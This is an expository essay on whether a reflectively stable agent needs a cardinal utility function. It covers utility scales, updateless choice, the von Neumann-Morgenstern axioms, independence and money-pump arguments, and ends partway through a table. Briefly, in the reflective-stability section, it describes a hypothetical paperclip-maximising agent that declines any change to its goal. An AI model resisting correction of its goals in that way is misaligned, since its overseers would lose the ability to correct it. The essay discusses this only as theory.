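# Whether a reflectively stable agent needs a cardinal utility function

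## What are cardinal utility, a policy and a reflectively stable agent?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it has preferences about outcomes but is unsure which will occur. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Most versions describe the agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under that option and adds up the products.

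This advice makes sense only if the gaps between the numbers mean something, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a rational agent's preferences must have that much structure. The usual argument that they must relies on the independence axiom, which requires an agent to prefer A to B exactly when it prefers a mixture of A with C to the same mixture of B with C, whatever C is. Much of the support for the axiom comes from cases in which an agent learns something midway through a plan and then chooses again. An agent that settled its whole plan in advance, and never wished to revise the way it decides, might not face those cases. Some theorists conclude that such an agent doesn't have to maximize expected utility, while others argue that any agent with no wish to change the way it decides must do so.

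### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Preference is a comparative attitude: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines it as an agent's taking one option to be more desirable or choice-worthy than another, without saying by how much. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the "ordinalists", argued that people's choices are the only secure basis for judgements of utility, and that choices reveal only an order. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their point with someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The first two columns of numbers below come from the textbook, and both match that order. The third column doubles each number in the first and adds five.

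| | Numbering 1 | Numbering 2 | Numbering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 3 | 100 | 11 |
| Coffee | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Milk | 1 | −8 | 7 |
| Gap from coffee up to tea | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Gap from milk up to coffee | 1 | 8 | 2 |

If utility is ordinal, all three numberings describe the same preferences, because only the ranking matters and the gaps between the numbers can be any size. If utility is cardinal, the ratio of one gap to another matters too, so numberings 1 and 3 describe the same preferences and numbering 2 describes different ones. The step from milk to coffee is as large as the step from coffee to tea in numberings 1 and 3, but less than a tenth as large in numbering 2. The only changes that leave cardinal preferences the same are those of the form *u′ = au + b*, with *a* greater than zero, which reset the unit and the zero point.

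Temperature works the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so "twice as hot" has no fixed meaning across the two scales, but equal differences on one are equal differences on the other. The textbook also counts scales such as length, where only the unit is arbitrary, as cardinal, but expected utility does not require a fixed zero.

The gaps start to matter once the agent faces a lottery, meaning any probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose the tea drinker can have coffee for certain or toss a fair coin for tea or milk. On numbering 1 the coin toss has an expected utility of 2, the same as coffee. On numbering 3 both come to 9, so changing the unit and zero preserves the tie. On numbering 2 the toss has an expected utility of 46 and coffee has 0. An agent with only ordinal utilities therefore cannot choose by maximising expected utility, because the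 answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, instead inferred the gaps from an agent's choices under uncertainty, assuming those choices meet certain conditions.

Utility gaps obtained in this way need not measure how intensely the agent enjoys anything. *On The Independence Axiom* criticizes writers for often conflating the two. A person might find each extra cup of tea exactly as pleasant as the last and still refuse to gamble cups of tea at even odds. Because of that caution about risk, the gaps between the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would shrink with each extra cup, even though the pleasure per cup is constant.

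### Policies and updating

A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, an agent that will check whether a barometer is falling or steady, and then decide whether to carry an umbrella, has two possible actions for each of two observations, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 policies. With three actions and five observations, there are 3⁵, or 243, policies. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats anything the agent remembers as part of its observation, so a policy there covers what the agent would do after any history.

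The agent's prior is the probabilities it holds before it observes anything. Suppose the barometer agent's prior gives probability 0.3 to a falling reading followed by rain, 0.1 to a falling reading and no rain, 0.1 to a steady reading and rain, and 0.5 to a steady reading and no rain. Carrying the umbrella has utility 7 whether or not it rains. Going without it has utility 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

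| Policy | Falling reading | Steady reading | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Carry | Carry | 7.0 |
| Follow the barometer | Carry | Leave | 7.8 |
| Defy the barometer | Leave | Carry | 5.2 |
| Never carry | Leave | Leave | 6.0 |

An agent can use the barometer in two ways. The familiar way is to wait for the reading and update on it. After a falling reading, the agent discards every possibility with a steady reading and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, by Bayes' rule. The chance of rain becomes 0.3 out of 0.4, or 75 per cent. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 2.5 and carrying it 7, so the agent carries it. After a steady reading, the chance of rain is one in six and leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.3, so the agent leaves it. The other way is to compare the four policies in the table before looking at the barometer, pick the best,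 and follow it once the reading is in. Theorists call an agent that does this updateless.

Both methods lead to the same behaviour here because the expected utility of a policy is the sum of a part for falling readings and a part for steady ones, and the action chosen for one reading doesn't affect the other reading's part. Picking the best action for each reading separately therefore also produces the best policy. Arbital's online reference entry *Updateless decision theories* states more generally that the two methods yield identical policies in normal problems and can differ where payoffs depend on what the agent would have done after some other observation.

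Counterfactual mugging is the standard example of a case where updating and ranking policies lead to different choices, and Demski and his co-authors use it to motivate updateless decision theory. A being that predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on the result expects only to lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. An agent that ranks policies by their expected value under its prior pays, because the policy of paying is worth $45 (half of −$10 plus half of $100) and the policy of refusing is worth $0.

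These sums treat dollars as utilities, and most published definitions of updateless choice also assume expected utility. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) defines the chosen policy as the one with the highest expected utility. But Wei Dai, who originated the theory, called expected utility a "temporary placeholder" for a better treatment of mathematical uncertainty (*Towards a New Decision Theory*, 2009). Choosing a policy in advance requires some way to rank policies using the prior, but this leaves open whether the ranking must come from a weighted average.

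### Reflective stability

Suppose someone offers the updating agent the chance to rewrite its decision rule before the toss and before the being makes its prediction. Judged by its current rule, becoming an agent that pays is worth $45 and staying the same is worth nothing, so it will replace the rule. An agent that already ranks policies by its prior has no such motive in this case, because the rule it would install is the one it has.

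Informally, an agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its way of making decisions even if it could change it or choose its successor. The entry *reflective stability* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI research, adds that an agent is stable "in some regard" and may be unstable in others. The entry's example is an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains why that goal persists. The agent judges any proposed change of goal by its current goal and foresees that a successor with other aims would make fewer paperclips, so it declines the change. The same agent could still want to change how it reasons about predictors.

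A reflectively stable agent can still decide in a way that many theorists think mistaken. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* says that at least two decision theories seem to approve of themselves. One is updateless decision theory. The other, nicknamed "son of CDT", is what an agent would turn itself into if it began with causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects. No agent can be stable in every conceivable environment, because, as a footnote in *Why Reflective Stability is Important* points out, an all-powerful being might punish any agent that failed to alter its source code. Formal treatments have to exclude such cases. Demski and his co-authors do so with a "fairness" assumption, under which the expected utility of a policy depends only on the behaviour it produces.

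Formal definitions of reflective stability differ, and the choice of definition affects whether stability leads to expected utility. Demski and colleagues start with an agent that maximises expected utility and prove that, given fairness, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Expected utility is a premise of their theorem, so the theorem cannot show that stable agents need it. The essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* instead derives expected utility maximisation from two conditions on a retiring leader, who must pick a successor to face a randomly drawn choice among lotteries. The first condition is that the leader's own choice depends only on the list of lotteries on offer. The second is that the leader is stable, meaning that the successor they pick gets the same results as one who would act as the leader would. A reader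 who doubts the conclusion will want to examine the first condition closely.

The definitions also differ in strictness. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility meets some threshold. It would approve of another satisficer as its successor, but it would equally approve of a maximiser, which can be expected to meet the threshold too. The satisficer is therefore unstable under the Alignment Forum's definition, which requires an agent to build only successors like itself. A satisficer that regards all acceptable options as equally good would pass the weaker test in the theorem of Demski and his co-authors, which requires only that the agent have no strict preference for changing.

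### What it would mean to need one

The word "needs" has at least three readings here, and an argument that succeeds on one can fail on another.

On a descriptive reading, an agent needs a cardinal utility function if its choices fit one. This reading has little content unless it includes a uniqueness condition, which requires the choices to fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities and leave only the unit and the zero free. Anyone can number the barometer agent's four policies 4, 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference and declare the gaps equal, but 100, 5, 2 and 0 would fit the same ranking.

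On a normative reading, rationality requires the agent to have a cardinal utility function. Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, describes Bayesian rationality as a requirement to attach probabilities to events, maximise the expected value of a utility function that is unique up to cardinal equivalence, and revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule when new information arrives. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out a well-known defence, on which an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is disposed to make sequences of choices that are sure to leave it worse off than it could have been. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the core requirements can be justified only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. Wanting this is not the same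 as being reflectively stable, but the two are close enough that her restriction may matter less for reflectively stable agents than for people in general.

On the remaining, computational reading, the agent must store utilities and calculate with them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that naive applications of decision theory take probabilities and utilities as given and compute what to do, while justifications of the theory usually go in the opposite direction, starting from the agent's preferences. Such a justification can show that an agent's choices match some utility function without showing that the agent uses one. In McAllister's account of updateless choice, for example, once the algorithm has found its best policy and remembers it, it can look up every later action and never compute an expected utility again. Theorists can also use utilities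 in a theory without thinking that agents need them. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind of preferences "for simplicity" and add that the problems they discuss arise however one encodes preferences.

Discussions of the subject also tend to merge three claims about the agent: that it must maximise expected utility, that it must have cardinal utilities, and that it must have more than a ranking of policies. Simple examples show that these claims are distinct. Suppose an agent scores a lottery by the midpoint between its average utility and its worst utility. On numbering 1 in the table of drinks, the coin toss between tea and milk scores 1.5 and loses to coffee at 2. On numbering 2 it scores 19 and beats coffee at 0. This agent's choices depend on the gaps between utilities, so it uses cardinal utilities, but it does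 not maximise expected utility. An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome picks coffee on every numbering, so it does not need the gaps.

To act, the barometer agent only has to know that following the barometer ranks first, so an ordering of the four policies is enough. The dispute about gaps concerns outcomes, however, and an agent that consults only a ranking of policies could still make choices that determine a cardinal utility for outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also began with only an ordering, in their case of lotteries, and showed that it fixes the gaps between outcomes if it satisfies their axioms. A ranking of policies could do the same if the set of policies is rich enough and the ranking regular enough.

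## How do choices among lotteries fix a cardinal scale?

### How economists dropped measurable utility and recovered it

Expected utility is older than the dispute about whether utility is ordinal. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra unit of wealth matters less to a person than the one before, and that people should judge a gamble by the average subjective value of its outcomes instead of the average sum of money. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) illustrates the idea with a one-time wager that offers even odds of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000. The wager gains $500 on average, but a prudent person may still refuse it because the loss would take away more value than the win would add. Bernoulli started from these subjective values, which described how much wealth mattered to a person whether or not that person ever gambled.

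Late nineteenth-century economists, including Jevons, Walras and Marshall, built their theory of the consumer on this kind of value, which they called utility, and argued about how precisely anyone could measure it. Interest in that argument faded as the ordinalists' view took hold. The theory of the consumer needs only an ordering, since a shopper buys the highest-ranked bundle of goods he can afford, whatever the size of the gaps between bundles. Utility in this ordinal sense, as the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* puts it, is "not something people seek or accumulate".

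In the 1920s and 1930s, a few economists still wanted to measure how much more people prefer one option to another. Frisch, Lange and Alt each proposed axioms for comparing differences in preference, with no mention of chance. Fishburn explains their approach with sums of money. Someone names the sum *x* at which they prefer $100 to *x* as strongly as they prefer *x* to $0. If the answer is $40, then $40 lies halfway between $0 and $100 on the utility scale, and similar questions fill in the rest. An ordinalist who accepts only choices as evidence can reject this method, since no choice among sure sums of money would confirm the answer.

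Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, still used choices as evidence but added gambles to the options. Ramsey's task was harder because he did not assume that the agent knows the probabilities. A person who bets on rain may think rain likely or may badly want the prize, and *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes the problem as one of separating what belief and desire each contribute to a choice. Ramsey's solution uses an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake. Suppose an agent prefers tea to milk but does not care whether a gamble gives tea if such a proposition is true and milk if it is false, or the reverse. The agent must think the proposition as likely to be true as false, so a theorist can use it as a fair coin. If the agent is also indifferent between either gamble and coffee, the utility of coffee is halfway between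 those of milk and tea.

Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Ramsey never gave a full proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made the problem easier by using lotteries with known probabilities. Their book came out in 1944, just after economists had rebuilt their subject on preferences and eliminated utility "seemingly once and for all", as Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002) puts it.

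### Building the scale

The drinker from the earlier example prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Milk, the worst outcome, gets utility 0, and tea, the best, gets utility 1. These numbers are arbitrary and only set the scale's zero and unit. To place coffee on the scale, an experimenter offers the drinker a series of choices between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability *p* and milk otherwise. When *p* is close to 1, the drinker takes the lottery, and when *p* is close to 0, the drinker takes the coffee. Suppose the drinker is indifferent at *p* = 0.6. The expected utility of that lottery is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the utility of coffee must also be 0.6.

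Any utility between 0 and 1 would place coffee between milk and tea, but a utility of 0.4 would wrongly rank coffee below an even chance of tea or milk for this drinker.

| | Coffee at 0.6 | Coffee at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the drinks | Tea, coffee, milk | Tea, coffee, milk |
| Utility of coffee for certain | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of an even chance of tea or milk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Option with the higher expected utility | Coffee | The gamble |

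This drinker needs a 60 per cent chance of tea before a gamble is as good as coffee, and so turns down a 50 per cent chance. Only the left-hand column fits that choice.

The same method can place outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* covers outcomes better than the best one so far. If the drinker is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of wine or milk, then half the utility of wine equals 1, so wine has utility 2. For an outcome worse than milk, the lottery must include a chance of tea to offset it. If the drinker is indifferent between milk for certain and a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of tea and an 80 per cent chance of salt water, then 0 = 0.2 + 0.8 × *u*(salt water), so salt water has utility −0.25.

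This procedure uses the expected utility formula to find the numbers that the formula needs, which can look circular. According to the textbook, it applies the formula backwards, from choices to utilities, as scientists do whenever they infer something they cannot observe from something they can. The inference can fail. Suppose the drinker likes juice exactly as much as a 30 per cent chance of tea and a 70 per cent chance of milk, which puts juice at 0.3. The formula then implies that the drinker will be indifferent between juice and an even chance of coffee or milk, since half of coffee's 0.6 is 0.3. The drinker's earlier answers do not guarantee this indifference, and if the drinker prefers one of the two, no assignment of utilities makes the formula fit all the answers.

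### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences pass every test of this kind. In the axioms below, A, B and C are any lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome with probability one.

- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
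- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C. Both mixtures leave some chance of A and some chance of C.
- Independence, as before: mixing A and B with any C in the same proportions leaves the agent's preference between them unchanged, provided the mixtures keep some chance of A or B.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when A has the higher expected value of *u*. This function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

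The theorem also assumes that the agent treats a compound lottery, which has other lotteries as prizes, as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. The textbook lists this as a separate axiom called Reduction. Fishburn's version doesn't need the axiom, because he defines a lottery as a probability distribution, and a mixture of two distributions is another distribution. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would violate Reduction.

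Completeness is a doubtful requirement when the options are very different. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a reasonable agent might be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other axioms. Different ways of filling them in can give different utility functions, so an agent with gaps in its ranking may fit a family of functions.

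Fishburn describes continuity as "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than an intuitive demand of rationality. Suppose the drinker preferred tea to coffee, but preferred coffee to any lottery with even the slightest chance of milk. Coffee's utility would then have to be below 1 but at least as high as every number below 1, and no real number is both. Many people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

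The usual defence of independence treats each mixture as a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines whether the agent gets C. If the agent gets C, it is equally well off whichever mixture it chose, so its preference between the mixtures should depend only on how it compares A with B. The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known case against the axiom in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets at random.

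| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 and lottery 3 to lottery 4. These preferences together violate independence, because the two lotteries in each pair pay the same on tickets 35–100, and without those tickets lottery 1 is identical to lottery 3 and lottery 2 to lottery 4. No utility function fits both preferences. If *u*($0) = 0, preferring lottery 2 to lottery 1 requires *u*($2,400) > 0.33 *u*($2,500) + 0.66 *u*($2,400), which simplifies to 0.34 *u*($2,400) > 0.33 *u*($2,500). Preferring lottery 3 to lottery 4 requires 0.33 *u*($2,500) > 0.34 *u*($2,400).

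People with these preferences can explain them. Lottery 2 guarantees $2,400, and a slightly larger prize does not seem worth the risk of getting nothing. Lotteries 3 and 4 both probably pay nothing, so one more losing ticket hardly matters. The dispute is whether the value of a prize on one ticket can depend on what the other tickets would have paid. Defenders of independence say it cannot, and some add that an agent who thinks otherwise runs into problems when it has to choose in stages.

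### How the proof works

Fishburn's proof uses the same procedure used to calibrate coffee and shows that it always gives consistent results. L(*p*) denotes the lottery that gives tea with probability *p* and milk otherwise. We assume for now that no other outcome is better than tea or worse than milk.

The argument first shows that the drinker always prefers a higher chance of tea. For example, the drinker prefers tea to milk, so independence implies that they prefer L(0.6) to milk. Replacing L(0.6) with milk half the time gives L(0.3), which by independence is worse than L(0.6). The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

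Every lottery R between milk and tea is exactly as good as one L(*p*). By completeness, the drinker can compare R with every L(*p*). Since L(*p*) improves as *p* rises, transitivity implies that the drinker's preference switches from R to L(*p*) at a single point. By continuity, the drinker is indifferent there. If the drinker strictly preferred L(*p*) at that point, they would also prefer a lottery with a slightly smaller chance of tea to R, so the switch would have come earlier. Similar reasoning rules out a strict preference for R. The probability at the switch, *f*(R), is higher for one lottery than for another exactly when the drinker prefers the first.

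At this stage *f* is still only an ordinal measure, and its square would rank the lotteries just as well. Independence has so far done no more than establish that more tea is better, which many theories without the full axiom also accept. Its main contribution comes when the agent faces a mixture that gives R with probability *q* and S otherwise. By independence, the agent is indifferent if someone replaces R with L(*f*(R)) and S with L(*f*(S)). The new mixture contains only tea and milk, and its overall chance of tea is *q f*(R) + (1 − *q*) *f*(S), so

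*f*(*q*R + (1 − *q*)S) = *q f*(R) + (1 − *q*) *f*(S).

Mathematicians call a function with this property linear in the probabilities. Mixing in one outcome at a time can produce any lottery over a finite number of outcomes, so a lottery's *f* value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' *f* values. This is the expected utility formula, with *f* as the utility function. For example, a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of tea, a 50 per cent chance of coffee and a 30 per cent chance of milk has an *f* value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5, so it is as good as an even chance of tea or milk.

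To cover outcomes outside the range from milk to tea, Fishburn repeats the construction with wider pairs of endpoints and rescales each resulting function so that milk is still 0 and tea is still 1. The rescaled functions agree wherever they overlap, so together they form one utility function for all the lotteries.

To prove uniqueness, suppose another function *u′* also satisfies the formula. It must match the drinker's indifference between coffee and L(0.6), so *u′*(coffee) = 0.6 *u′*(tea) + 0.4 *u′*(milk). The same holds for every other outcome, with its own probability in place of 0.6, so the values of tea and milk determine all the others. This proof works only if the agent has preferences over a wide range of lotteries. Fishburn notes that with a more limited set, the utility function may still fit the same preferences after other kinds of changes. If the only lottery the drinker considered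 were an even chance of tea or milk, and the drinker preferred coffee to it, any value for coffee between 0.5 and 1 would fit.

### What remains without independence

Without independence, an agent can still rank lotteries. A lottery over tea, coffee and milk is a list of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle with a drink at each corner. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* cites the economist Gérard Debreu's theorem that if an agent's ranking of the points in any connected region of this kind is complete, transitive and continuous, some continuous function V represents it. Any order-preserving change to V represents the ranking equally well. Continuity here is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It requires that, for any given point, the set of points at least as good and the set of points no better both include their boundaries.

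V need not be linear in the probabilities. If an agent maximises expected utility, the lines joining equally good lotteries in the triangle are straight and parallel. Without independence, they can bend or fan out.

An agent that dislikes spread can violate independence. Suppose it gives milk the number 0, coffee 0.48 and tea 1, and scores a lottery by the average of these numbers minus half their variance. L(*p*) then scores 0.5*p* + 0.5*p*², which rises with *p* and equals 0.48 when *p* is 0.6. The agent is therefore indifferent between coffee and L(0.6), as the original drinker was. An even chance of coffee or milk has an average of 0.24 and a variance of 0.0576, so it scores 0.2112. L(0.32) has the same score, so the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries, whereas independence would require it to be indifferent between the even chance and L(0.3).

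Fitting the expected utility formula to this agent's choices would give inconsistent answers. Its choice between coffee and lotteries over tea and milk implies a utility of 0.6 for coffee, but its indifference between an even chance of coffee or milk and a 32 per cent chance of tea implies 0.64. The agent's ranking of lotteries is still orderly, and cubing every score would leave all its choices the same. Someone could work out coffee's score of 0.48 from those choices only if they already knew, or assumed, that the agent penalises variance in this particular way.

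### What the numbers measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory confused economists for about a decade. Fishburn blames partly their terse style and partly the word "utility", which had long meant a psychological quantity of satisfaction. In 1958 William Baumol described their measure as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal", because it is derived from only an ordering of lotteries. Daniel Ellsberg distinguished the old concept from the new in the title of a 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". *Ellsberg 1961*, a history of his work on decision theory, traces the article to his undergraduate thesis.

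On the narrow reading of the scale, coffee's utility of 0.6 is only the chance of tea at which the drinker is indifferent between coffee and the gamble. Caution about risk can make this number differ from strength of preference, as it did for the person who would not gamble cups of tea. The person who put $40 halfway between $0 and $100 by strength of preference might also be indifferent between $30 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $100, which makes $30 the halfway point on the scale built from gambles. Both scales put larger sums higher, and both are unique apart from the unit and zero, but they rank some gambles differently. If the person averaged strengths of preference, as Bernoulli proposed, they would choose the gamble over a sure $35. Instead they would take the $35, which breaks none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

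On the broader reading, gambles also reveal strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia introduces the lottery method as a way to measure how much better one holiday destination is than another, relative to a third. This reading requires the assumption that the function constructed from agents' choices is their true utility function. The textbook includes that assumption as an explicit premise in its argument that rational agents maximise expected utility.

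To defend that premise, a theorist must assume that strengths of preference exist apart from choices among gambles and are orderly enough to measure. Comparisons of strength need their own axioms, and Fishburn notes that with finitely many outcomes they may not fix a cardinal scale unless the outcomes are evenly spaced or belong to a richer set. The theorist must also assume that a rational agent values a chance of an outcome in proportion to how strongly it wants that outcome, which someone who simply dislikes taking risks does not do. The theorist could count that dislike as part of the outcome, so that getting milk after losing a gamble is worse than getting milk for certain. But then the lottery's prizes are no longer the sure outcomes at the ends of the scale, and the calibration cannot proceed as before.

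Choices among lotteries cannot settle whether the second assumption is true. Suppose the drinker's strength of preference is 0 for milk, 0.36 for coffee and 1 for tea, and the drinker evaluates a lottery by averaging the square roots of these numbers. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so this drinker makes the same choices as one who assigns coffee 0.6 and maximises expected utility. The expected utility version is simpler, but that is a weak reason to think it correctly describes how strongly the drinker wants coffee.

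A supporter of the broader reading can answer that strength of preference needs some basis. The textbook suggests that the natural way to compare the strength of an agent's motives is to see what it is prepared to do, such as accept a risk to get something. This is a reasonable way to define strength of preference, but it makes the link between strength and gambles true by definition, and the $40 answer then has to count as a mistake or as an answer to a different question.

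The narrow reading assumes less about psychology, but it also leaves the advice to maximise expected utility with less content. An agent that satisfies the axioms already maximises expected utility when it chooses among lotteries, and an agent that violates them has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function to maximise. Any argument for the advice must therefore be an argument for the axioms, including independence.

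On either reading, an agent that satisfies the axioms has a cardinal utility function, because its choices among lotteries fix the relative sizes of the gaps, whatever the gaps measure. If an agent violates independence, then on the narrow reading it has no cardinal utility unless some other rule for evaluating lotteries supplies one. On the broader reading, it may still want some things much more strongly than others, and a theorist could in principle measure those differences with questions like the one about $40.

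## Does breaking independence expose an agent to sure loss?

Defenders of independence argue that an agent who breaks it can end up paying for no gain when it chooses in stages. Decision theorists call a scheme of offers with this effect a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts a scheme as a money pump only if the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every choice it would face. However the chances turn out, the agent must do worse than it could have done, so losing a reasonable bet doesn't count.

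### Two pennies and a coin

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) builds a money pump from a simplified version of Allais's problem.

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of the prize | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | 100% | 0% |
| 1B | $5 million | 90% | 10% |
| 2A | $1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | $5 million | 45% | 55% |

Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But 2A is a half chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a half chance of playing 1B, since half of 90 per cent is 45 per cent. Independence therefore requires choosing the same letter in both pairs, so no utility function fits the common preferences, as with the ticket lotteries. An agent that maximises expected utility may choose either letter, and should choose B if the extra $4 million is worth more than one-ninth as much to it as the first million.

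Yudkowsky then adds a switch, which starts at A, and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the agent faces 2A but prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, and the agent now faces 1B but prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

| What the agent does | Result on heads | Result on tails |
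|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch at A | $0 | $1 million |
| Pays to move it to B and leaves it there | A loss of 1 cent | 90% chance of $5 million, less 1 cent |
| Pays to move it to B, then pays to move it back | A loss of 1 cent | $1 million, less 2 cents |

Yudkowsky describes only what happens on tails, but the agent also loses a penny on heads. The bottom row is therefore worse than the top row whichever way the coin lands. These losses are tiny, but with millions at stake the agent would presumably pay much more than a penny each time.

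As told, the story doesn't quite meet Gustafsson's standard. Yudkowsky never says that the agent knows about the second offer when it accepts the first, and an agent can lose money to a better-informed seller without being irrational. In a fair test, the agent would know the whole game from the start, and the result would depend on how it used that information.

### Hammond's derivation of independence

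Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, treated such games as decision trees, in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events. He showed that an agent whose behaviour in these trees meets certain conditions must satisfy independence. A small tree can illustrate the argument.

The agent gets a choice between A and B with probability *p*, and otherwise gets C. In the coin game, A is the sure million, B is the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, C is nothing and *p* is one half. The agent can plan to take A, which gives a mixture of A and C, or plan to take B, which gives a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Suppose the agent prefers A to B when choosing directly between them.

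1. If the agent reaches the choice, only A and B can still happen. Decision-tree separability requires it to choose as it would if someone had offered A and B outright, so it takes A.
2. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to carry out the plan it judged best at the start. Since it takes A, the plan to take A must be the one it judged best.
3. The agent judges each plan by the lottery that the plan produces. It therefore prefers the mixture of A and C to the mixture of B and C.

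The argument also works in reverse. If the agent prefers the mixture containing A, it initially plans to take A. Dynamic consistency ensures that it carries out this plan, and separability then implies that it would also take A in a simple choice. The argument holds for any C, so the two directions together give independence.

Step 3 also assumes that the agent doesn't care how the tree spreads the chances over its stages. This is close to the Reduction axiom for compound lotteries, and Hammond includes it in what he calls consequentialism. People who defend violations of independence usually accept this assumption and reject one of the other two conditions.

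Hammond had to assume continuity as well as independence to derive expected utility. He later acknowledged, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, that his earlier work could not deal satisfactorily with events of zero probability. An agent's plans for such events don't affect its expected utility, but a theory of behaviour in decision trees should still cover what the agent does if one occurs. In a more recent version of the argument, Hammond calls a family of preferences "prerational" if, roughly, planning by them avoids predictable regret. He proves that preferences are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and obey a related principle for events whose probabilities are unknown.

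None of these results shows that an agent must satisfy independence to avoid losing money. *On The Independence Axiom* stresses that Hammond's two conditions together imply independence, and that an agent could protect itself by keeping dynamic consistency and giving up separability. Anyone with the common preferences in the coin game must give up one of these conditions. After tails, they must either take the sure million, abandoning the plan they liked best, or refuse a million they would have accepted if someone had simply offered it.

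### Naive and sophisticated choosers

A naive chooser picks the plan it likes best among those still available, without considering whether it will carry the plan out. Before the toss in Yudkowsky's game, it prefers the plan of moving the switch to B and leaving it there, so it pays the first penny. After tails, it compares the remaining plans again, prefers the sure million, and pays the second penny. It pays both pennies even if it is told about both offers in advance.

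A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and works backwards from them. It knows that after tails it will pay to move the switch back, so it sees that paying the first penny would only lose money. It leaves the switch at A and keeps both pennies. It gets 2A when it would have preferred 2B, but it has not paid for anything it could have had for free.

Gustafsson describes a different decision tree in which this chooser can be exploited. In terms of the coin game, the switch starts at B, and the chooser can move it to A for free if the coin lands tails. Before the toss, a seller offers to lock the switch at B for, say, $100.

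| Plan | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the lock and stay at B | $0 | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Refuse the lock and move to A on tails | $0 | $1 million |
| Buy the lock | A loss of $100 | 90% chance of $5 million, less $100 |

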